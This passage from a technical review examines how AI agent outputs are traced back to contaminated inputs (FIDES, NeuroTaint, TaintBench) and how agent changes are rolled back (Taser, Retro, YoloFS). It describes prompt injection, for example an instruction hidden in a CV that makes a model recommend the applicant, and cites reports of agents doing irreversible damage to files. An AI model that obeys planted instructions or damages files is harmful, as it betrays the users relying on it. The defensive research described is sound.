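A tool like this might clear print_labels.py, but missed links would accumulate over a chain of model calls. If each call independently lost 1% of the true links, about 90% would remain after ten calls, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Štorek and colleagues instead estimate influence by slightly changing the numbers that represent a passage and measuring how far the model's probabilities for the next token move. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model recommends hiring the applicant. The hidden instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria.

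This method has trouble with plain copying. When the model copies 360.84 into the e-mail, it is probably almost certain of each digit, so a small change to the input barely moves the probabilities. Xu and colleagues prove that the quantity behind the estimate is at most

2(1 − p)‖J‖²

where p is the probability of the most likely token and ‖J‖ measures how strongly the passage moves the model's scores. With p = 0.999, the factor in front of ‖J‖² is only 0.002. On the fifth of outputs where the models were most confident, the method ranked a used input above an unused one 49% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the version of the method. Guessing would achieve 50%. Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall in their own tests, but those looked for attacks and privacy leaks.

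Removing a passage to see whether the output changes avoids this problem but can fail when a value appears more than once. If invoice_eur gives the amount in a row and again as a total, removing either one leaves the other for the model to copy. When Xu and colleagues added two copies of a value to the prompt, the removal test's success at ranking inputs fell from 93–97% to 54–69%. An investigator would need to change every copy together, just as it makes sense to test several wrong writes as a set.

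Xu and colleagues used three other language models to judge which inputs the models had used in each case, rather than observing this directly. The judges' agreement before discussion was substantial but not complete, with a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The 12–14% figure is therefore itself an estimate by models. In a separate test, the researchers planted unique names, words, numbers and web addresses in prompts. The planted value appeared word for word in 476 outputs, which proves the link without anyone's judgement. Sightline found all 476, though such copies are probably the easiest links to find.

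### The labels of FIDES

Many trackers for agents label the messages that enter and leave the model without looking inside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes passing labels through a language model as an open problem and says that, for now, the output has to take the labels of all the inputs.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in FIDES, a program that passes messages between a model and its tools. FIDES labels each message, tool call, tool argument and tool result. Each label covers confidentiality, such as who may read the data, and integrity, which can be either "trusted" or "untrusted" or a set of people who may have written the data. If one text has the integrity label {A, B} and another has {B, C}, their combination has {A, B, C}. To trace an agent's mistake, one could list the first agent session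 as a possible writer.

FIDES gives the model's reply the combined label of the whole conversation. If both files were in the conversation, the e-mail and the script would both carry the label of the first session.

FIDES can avoid this by hiding data from the model. It stores the content of invoice_eur in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to attach that variable to the e-mail, and FIDES inserts the content after the model has finished. The e-mail carries the invoice's label, but the script doesn't, because the model never read the invoice. Precision and recall would both be 1/1.

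This stops working once the model has to read the invoice, for example to explain to the customer why the amount has risen. Everything it writes afterwards carries the label. As a compromise, FIDES has a second, isolated model read the invoice and return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A security policy might accept that answer because an attacker can't fit much into it. But a one-word answer can do as much damage as a longer one if it is wrong. For example, if the user wanted the manager copied in on reminders over 300 euros, a wrong yes about the amount would send the manager an e-mail that should have gone only to the customer.

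Costa and colleagues guarantee control over the data passed in tool calls, but not over what the choice of calls reveals. If the wrong amount made the agent skip a call, there would be no message or argument to carry the label. *SPA* (2026) covers some of these decisions by checking an explicit plan with branches and loops. A step inside a branch also takes the label of the condition, much as in Dytan, and stored items keep their labels between requests. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether each tool argument's value came from the user's prompt or from something the agent retrieved.

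### NeuroTaint

FIDES labels everything the model might have used, while NeuroTaint, the tool presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), is designed to identify what the model did use. NeuroTaint builds a graph from the agent's log, in which each node is a tool call with its arguments, its labels and its session.

If the agent saves a note to its long-term memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the note. An agent could store "customer owes 360.84" on Monday and write the e-mail on Thursday, and the graph would still connect the note to the e-mail. But if the report program ran outside the agent's tools, the graph wouldn't cover the path from rates.csv through that program to invoice_eur, and another tracker would have to record it.

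NeuroTaint makes its decision when the agent calls a sink, such as a tool that sends e-mail. It runs up to five checks:

- It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source text when the agent read it.
- It looks for text that the source and the tool's arguments have in common. The length of the longest common sequence must be at least 15% of the length of the shorter text.
- It compares their meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The usual threshold is a similarity of 0.60.
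- It splits a long source into pieces and compares each one separately.
- If it still finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text, such as "No relevant information found."

Cai and colleagues tested it on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios, with 20 in each of 20 agent frameworks. The source is supposed to influence the sink in half of the scenarios. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and counted a link as detected if the tool reported it at least three times. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

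| Tool | True links found | False links reported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 of 200 | 16 of 200 | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 of 200 | 106 of 200 | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario (calculated) | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

FIDES scored lower than a tool that flags everything, which is odd because its rule should catch nearly every influence within a single conversation. It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, but excluding those would raise its F1 only to 0.58. Cai and colleagues describe their FIDES baseline as relying on labelled sources and sinks and known paths between tools, so they may not have tested the rule that Costa and colleagues describe. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good NeuroTaint is.

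In its own evaluation, NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 links that crossed sessions or agents, and 37 of 40 in which the source affected only the agent's decision. But it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output merely covered the same topic as the source. Files from the same office often share a topic. For example, a reminder based on invoice_usd would look much like one based on invoice_eur. If all 200 scenarios without a true link had been like those 14 and been flagged too, only 187 of 387 flags would have been correct, a precision of 48%.

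The choice of thresholds may also have reduced false alarms in the tests. Cai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60 to compare meaning under what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies applied to the scenarios without a true link, the threshold depended on whether a link existed. An investigator doesn't know that in advance and should expect more false alarms.

### Whether a model's judgement proves influence

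TaintBench takes its correct answers from the design of each scenario, which avoids judging a tracker by its own output. However, the labels record what each source was meant to do, which may differ from what happened. Two of the researchers reviewed all 400 templates and a sample of runs before calculating the results.

NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547 when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead. The NeuroTaint paper explains that stronger models may refuse to follow a planted instruction, so the data never reaches the sink. If so, some of the links counted as missed never existed.

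The last of NeuroTaint's five checks is also weaker than it appears. Cai and colleagues define influence by comparing two runs, and one of their examples describes querying the agent again. But in the prompt they print, a model reads the two contexts and predicts what the agent would do. The model also reports its own confidence, which they say isn't a calibrated probability. The good results on TaintBench mean that these predictions usually match the scenario designs. Many of those scenarios contain instructions written to redirect the agent, while a wrong exchange rate contains no instruction for the model to notice.

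The prediction also doesn't measure whether an error in the amount affected what the agent did. If the invoice read "No relevant information found", the agent would probably not send a reminder at all, whether the original amount was right or wrong. To test for contamination, the investigator should change only the amount, replacing 360.84 with 216.84 everywhere in the invoice.

Running the model on both versions would be better evidence than asking another model to guess. Because replies can vary even when the input is the same, each version would need several runs. In the case of the manager's copy, the quantity to estimate is

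P(manager copied | 360.84) − P(manager copied | 216.84)

If the agent copied in the manager in 20 of 20 runs with the wrong amount and in none of 20 with the right one, the amount almost certainly affects that decision. If it did so in 11 runs with the wrong amount and 9 with the right one, the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear result shows only how the model tends to respond and can't establish what caused one past reply, and the provider may have withdrawn the model before the test can be run. For print_labels.py, comparing what the scripts do makes more sense than comparing their exact text, since the wording of a comment could differ between any two runs.

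A model's judgement doesn't prove that an output depends on the contaminated data. It is useful for deciding which outputs to check first, but a "no" from the model isn't a safe reason to clear a file.

Asking the agent for its sources wouldn't settle what influenced its actions either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. A false note in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The survey also lists the FIDES and NeuroTaint papers as not yet peer-reviewed, and its catalogue contains no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain.

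### Following the chain past the model

Only some of the steps after the agent's write involve this kind of estimate:

| Step | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| A tool copies invoice_eur to another folder | Tags identify the exact bytes |
| The agent attaches the invoice without the model reading it | The variable identifies the invoice |
| The model writes the e-mail | The saved request lists what it could have used; a distinctive value such as 360.84 confirms a link |
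| A compiler builds a program from code that the agent wrote | A second run with corrected code shows what changes |
| Someone runs print_labels.py | Tags, a replay or a second run |

A compiler bases many of its decisions on comparisons, so data-flow tags may disappear during compilation. But it normally produces the same program from the same code and settings, so the investigator can correct the code, compile it again and compare the results. The investigator can also correct and rerun a script if its other inputs are available. Once print_labels.py is on disk, a byte-level tracker can follow the data it handles, as it would for any ordinary program.

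At the model step, the natural unit for attribution is a single call. In the agent loop that Costa and colleagues describe, each request contains the conversation so far, so a log of the requests shows everything the model could have read, unless the provider keeps a memory of its own. The file invoice_eur could therefore have influenced print_labels.py only if the agent opened it before writing the script, because otherwise the invoice wasn't in the request.

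Finding a distinctive value from the contaminated data in the model's output can confirm a possible link. Its absence doesn't rule the link out, because the model might have written "about 361 euros" or called the balance unusually high.

It probably makes sense to mark confirmed and possible links differently and keep them distinct in later steps. Suppose print_labels.py writes a list of the labels it has printed. Byte-level tracking can show exactly which parts of labels.txt ended up in that list. But any link from the list back to the euro rate passes through the model, which wrote the script, so that link is still only possible.

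## What attribution errors cost when an agent's changes are undone

After a tracker reports which files an agent's mistake may have affected, someone has to decide whether to undo the changes to each one, by restoring an earlier version or generating a new one. A false dependency leads them to discard good work, and a missed one leaves a wrong file in use. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) calls this an inherent trade-off, because a recovery tool that ignores more dependencies saves more good data but also misses more damage.

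The better choice for one file depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the file is contaminated, L the loss from leaving it in use if it is wrong, and W the loss from undoing it if it is good. Leaving the file alone then costs p × L on average, and undoing it costs (1 − p) × W. It makes sense to undo the file when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

or, equivalently, when p > W / (L + W).

### A cheap rebuild and a day of edits

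In the exchange-rate example, the process-file graph flags four files, two of which are contaminated. Someone who knew only that would set p to 0.5 for each file. Suppose a wrong file costs $200 in corrections and complaints.

The report program can regenerate invoice_usd for about $2, so the threshold is 2/202, or about 1%. On average, leaving the file alone costs $100 and undoing it costs $1, so it should be undone.

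If an employee has since spent a day correcting addresses in labels.txt by hand, work worth $400, the threshold rises to 400/600, or about 67%. Undoing the file now costs $200 on average and leaving it costs $100, so it should stay. A $20 check would be better still if it could settle whether the labels are right.

The rule assumes that undoing a contaminated file destroys nothing of value. But restoring an old version of labels.txt would destroy the day's edits whether or not the file was contaminated. The condition for restoring it then becomes p × L > W, which is false for these numbers even if p is 1, so the employee should correct the file in place instead.

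The rule also applies to files that the tracker didn't flag. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are contaminated, and a tracker with no false dependencies has a recall of 50%. It leaves 980 files unflagged, 20 of them wrong, so p is about 2% for each. If each file costs $2 to regenerate, regenerating all 980 is cheaper than leaving them alone. With a recall of 90%, p falls to about 0.4%, and leaving them alone is cheaper.

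### Taser's policies

Taser recovers files after break-ins and administrators' mistakes. It logs system calls and passes marks forward from the source of the damage, much as one would trace effects through a process-file graph. To restore a marked file's contents, it starts with the version in an old snapshot and replays the recorded writes up to the first marked one.

Marks that follow every dependency reach a great many good files, so Taser lets the administrator choose which dependencies to ignore:

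| Policy | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| Conservative | nothing |
| NoI | signals and other direct communication between processes |
| NoIA | also reading a file's attributes, such as its owner and permissions |
| NoIAN | also reading file names |
| NoIANC | also reading file contents |

Taser has two other ways to limit marks. A server process loses its mark when it starts reading from a different network connection, which resembles BEEP's division into execution units. The administrator can also white-list a file so that processes reading it don't receive the file's mark.

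Goel and colleagues staged six incidents on a server while simulated visitors used its photo albums. They determined the correct recovery by examining every file that had changed since the attack. The table lists false positives, then false negatives, for recovery one week later. "Snapshot" means undoing everything since the attack.

| Incident | Correct recovery actions | Snapshot | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC |
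|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal storage | 507 | 4,154 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Deleted source code | 739 | 5,338 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered grades | 167 | 4,617 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Altered database | 3 | 2,557 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Software installed in the wrong place | 350 | 5,006 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak password | 39 | 4,982 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
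| Weak password, server marks never removed | 39 | 4,982 / 0 | 701 / 0 | 701 / 0 | 126 / 0 |

Treating each server process as one unit lowers NoI's precision from 78% (39/50) to about 5% (39/740), as the last row shows.

These low error counts depend on white lists that the researchers adjusted during the tests. In the illegal-storage incident, the attacker changed the password file, which every later login reads, so Taser initially marked all those sessions. Adding the password files to the white list removed the false positives, but NoIAN and NoIANC then missed the attacker's second login and the two pictures he downloaded during it.

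The table also makes the database result look better than it was. It shows no false positives for NoI, but Goel and colleagues say they couldn't recover legitimate database updates made after the attacker's changes. The later paper on Retro counts this case as a false positive for both NoI and NoIAN.

No policy was best in every incident, so Goel and colleagues ran several and compared the results. Actions that all the policies agreed on were probably right, and the administrator checked the rest. For illegal storage, the NoI and NoIANC policies disagreed on only nine actions. This is a practical way to use an imprecise tracker, because a person needs to examine only the doubtful files.

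NoIANC would be a bad choice for undoing the wrong exchange rate. It ignores reads of file contents, which is how the rate reached the report program, so it would restore rates.csv but leave both contaminated outputs in place. It works better against intruders, whose own processes do much of the damage.

### Retro and re-execution

Taser can take a file back to an earlier state, but it can't produce the invoice that the program would have written with the correct rate. Retro, a system from 2010 that Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe, does this by running the affected programs again. It records system calls and their data, takes periodic snapshots of the disk, and repairs the damage in time order:

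- The administrator identifies the unwanted action. Retro restores what it changed and replaces the action with a harmless one, such as a write of zero bytes.
- Retro finds the next recorded action that used something it has restored or changed, and compares the action's new input with the old one.
- If the inputs are equivalent, Retro skips the action. If they differ, it restores the earlier state of whatever the action changed and runs the action again.
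- It continues until no affected actions remain.

After Retro restores rates.csv, the report program's read returns different bytes, so Retro reruns the program. The program now writes a different invoice_eur and writes "normal" to status.txt. The dollar invoice and the labels are unchanged, so Retro doesn't rerun any program merely because it read those files. Retro compares outputs much as dual execution does, but after someone has found the error.

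Re-execution can therefore repair a false dependency. The graph wrongly links rates.csv to labels.txt, but the rerun produces the same labels, so the employee's edits survive. In the undo rule, W falls from the value of the lost work to just the computing time for a rerun. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to a similar, long-established database algorithm, Delete and Rederive, which deletes every row a change might affect and then restores those that other data still supports.

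Retro accepts new system calls from a rerun program, so a rerun can also produce a write that the original run skipped. That would fix the case where the wrong rate made the program leave yesterday's status.txt in place. But re-execution can't repair a missed dependency between programs, because Retro reruns only programs that its graph connects to the error.

Retro also divides some work into smaller units. A login program looks up one user in the password file, so Retro can rerun just that lookup. If it returns the same entry as before, Retro doesn't have to rerun the rest of the login.

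Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two that they had recorded on a honeypot, two that they designed to be difficult, and the six incidents from the Taser paper. For the first four, they counted the processes, functions and files that Retro had to repair, with and without the comparison of inputs:

| Attack | Repaired with comparison | Repaired without comparison | Questions for the user |
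|---|---|---|---|
| Changed password | 7 | 724 | 1 |
| Deleted log entries | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| New account and altered script | 190 | 874 | 1 |
| Replaced login server | 880 | 880 | 3 |

The comparison saved nothing when the attacker replaced the login server, because every later login really did run the attacker's program.

Kim and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in any of the ten cases, although they don't describe a check of every changed file like the one for Taser. They say in their summary that six cases required no user input, but their detailed results show only five. In most of the others, the user only had to confirm that Retro could ignore a login. After the login server was replaced, the administrator would have had to repeat three remote sessions by hand. After a faulty browser plug-in, the user had to either repeat his browsing or ignore it. He ignored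 it because he knew the browser had saved nothing worth keeping, so the clean result in that case depends partly on his judgement.

Retro's recording slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35%, and two much heavier workloads by 89% and 127% on a single processor core. Like Arnold, Retro can restart a process only from its beginning. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) presents an early prototype that addresses long-running programs and attacks that spread between machines.

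### What a rerun can't put right

A rerun can't recall an invoice that has already gone to a customer. If a repair changes what a user saw on screen, Retro e-mails that user the differences. If it changes network traffic, the user can ignore the change, send the new data or resolve it by hand. None of this reverses a decision somebody made after reading the wrong figure.

Sending a request again can do new damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that a retry is safe only with evidence that the original request never ran, that repeating it is harmless, or that the server will recognise the duplicate. After a restore, an agent may word its request slightly differently, so the server may treat it as new. A customer could then receive two reminders, or a supplier two payments.

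Reruns can also differ for reasons unrelated to the error. Kim and colleagues found that if Retro removed an attacker's account and repeated the command that created the next user's account, that user, Alice, would have received a different ID number, and Retro would have had to rerun her whole session. They changed the command's repair procedure to try her original number first. A new timestamp or random number on invoice_usd could also make a good file look changed and spread the repair to every program that had read it.

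Model calls make undoing an agent's changes harder. If an agent read the wrong invoice, correcting the mistake changes the request to the model, so the saved reply no longer matches the request. A new reply may differ even in parts that don't depend on the invoice amount. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) proves that, without a way to attribute the model's output to parts of its input, only what the agent produced before the bad read is certain to be unaffected. Everything later would have to be replayed or checked.

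### Rollback systems for agents

Recovery matters because agents do cause permanent damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated exploits involved harm that nobody could fully reverse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory.

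Many of the 2026 systems go back to an earlier point instead of working out which later files depend on the error:

- OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), can undo its latest file operation or restore changed files from a snapshot of an earlier step. The log of file operations misses changes made by shell commands, which is why it also takes snapshots.
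- *ElephantAgent* (2026) restores the agent's whole state from the latest available checkpoint before the step that an auditor has flagged. All 10 test recoveries succeeded, but this method also discards any good changes to that state since the checkpoint.
- *HerAgent* (2026) returns to the start of a block of set-up commands. Versions that repaired single commands tended to fix the visible symptom and leave its earlier cause in place, while regenerating the whole script risked changing parts that worked.

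Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS instead holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user approves them. Agents found and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. If the report program read only approved files, it couldn't use the wrong rate before the review. But the user could easily approve two transposed digits by mistake, and someone would then still have to find the affected invoices.

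Other systems do follow dependencies. *REVISE* (2026) checks whether each small piece of work in an agent's workflow is still valid after a revision, so it can keep later work that it proves safe. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces a faulty memory through the agent's later claims, plans, tool calls and memories. It keeps a step that also cites a source the fault didn't reach, and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the final answer.

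In 150 test cases, Wang and colleagues' method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the strongest alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the error returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their method's narrower repair. Their test for keeping a step is also lenient, since the method keeps a plan that sets a destination and a budget even if one sound source supports only the destination.

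These two systems work with workflow steps and memory records, not every file on the machine, so, like NeuroTaint, they can't follow the rate through a program that runs outside the agent's trace. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) records which of an agent's commands last wrote each position in a file, precisely enough to distinguish the euro rate from the dollar rate. But it covers only the agent's own commands, and uses this information to train agents, not to undo their changes.

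A rollback can also look complete when it isn't. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures completeness against the affected items the investigator has discovered. If a tracker missed status.txt, a rollback could score 100% and still leave the wrong word in that file.

### What each method would undo

The table compares the methods on the exchange-rate example, assuming that someone undoes every file a method flags. It also assumes that each wrong file left in use costs $200 and that undoing a good file costs $2, except for the hand-edited labels, which cost $400 to undo.

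| Method | Files undone | Good files undone | Wrong files left | Cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring only rates.csv, or Taser with NoIANC | none | none | invoice_eur, status.txt | $400 |
| Process-file graph, or Taser with NoI or NoIAN | all four | invoice_usd, labels.txt | none | $402 |
| Execution units, one pass per file | invoice_eur, invoice_usd, status.txt | invoice_usd | none | $2 |
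| Byte-level tracking, whole file tagged | invoice_eur, invoice_usd | invoice_usd | status.txt | $202 |
| Byte-level tracking, 8 bytes tagged | invoice_eur | none | status.txt | $200 |
| Byte-level tracking, 8 bytes tagged, branches followed | invoice_eur, status.txt | none | none | $0 |
| Retro | invoice_eur, status.txt | none | none | $0, plus the rerun |

The process-file graph has the most expensive errors here, but $400 of the $402 comes from labels.txt. Someone who applied the undo rule to its four flags would regenerate the invoices and the status file and leave the labels alone, reducing the cost to $2. Byte-level tracking of the 8 bytes makes only one error, but the rule can't recover status.txt without some other reason to suspect it. Following branches avoids that error, but if the program is the version that stops early on an invalid rate, undoing every flagged file would again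 cost $402.
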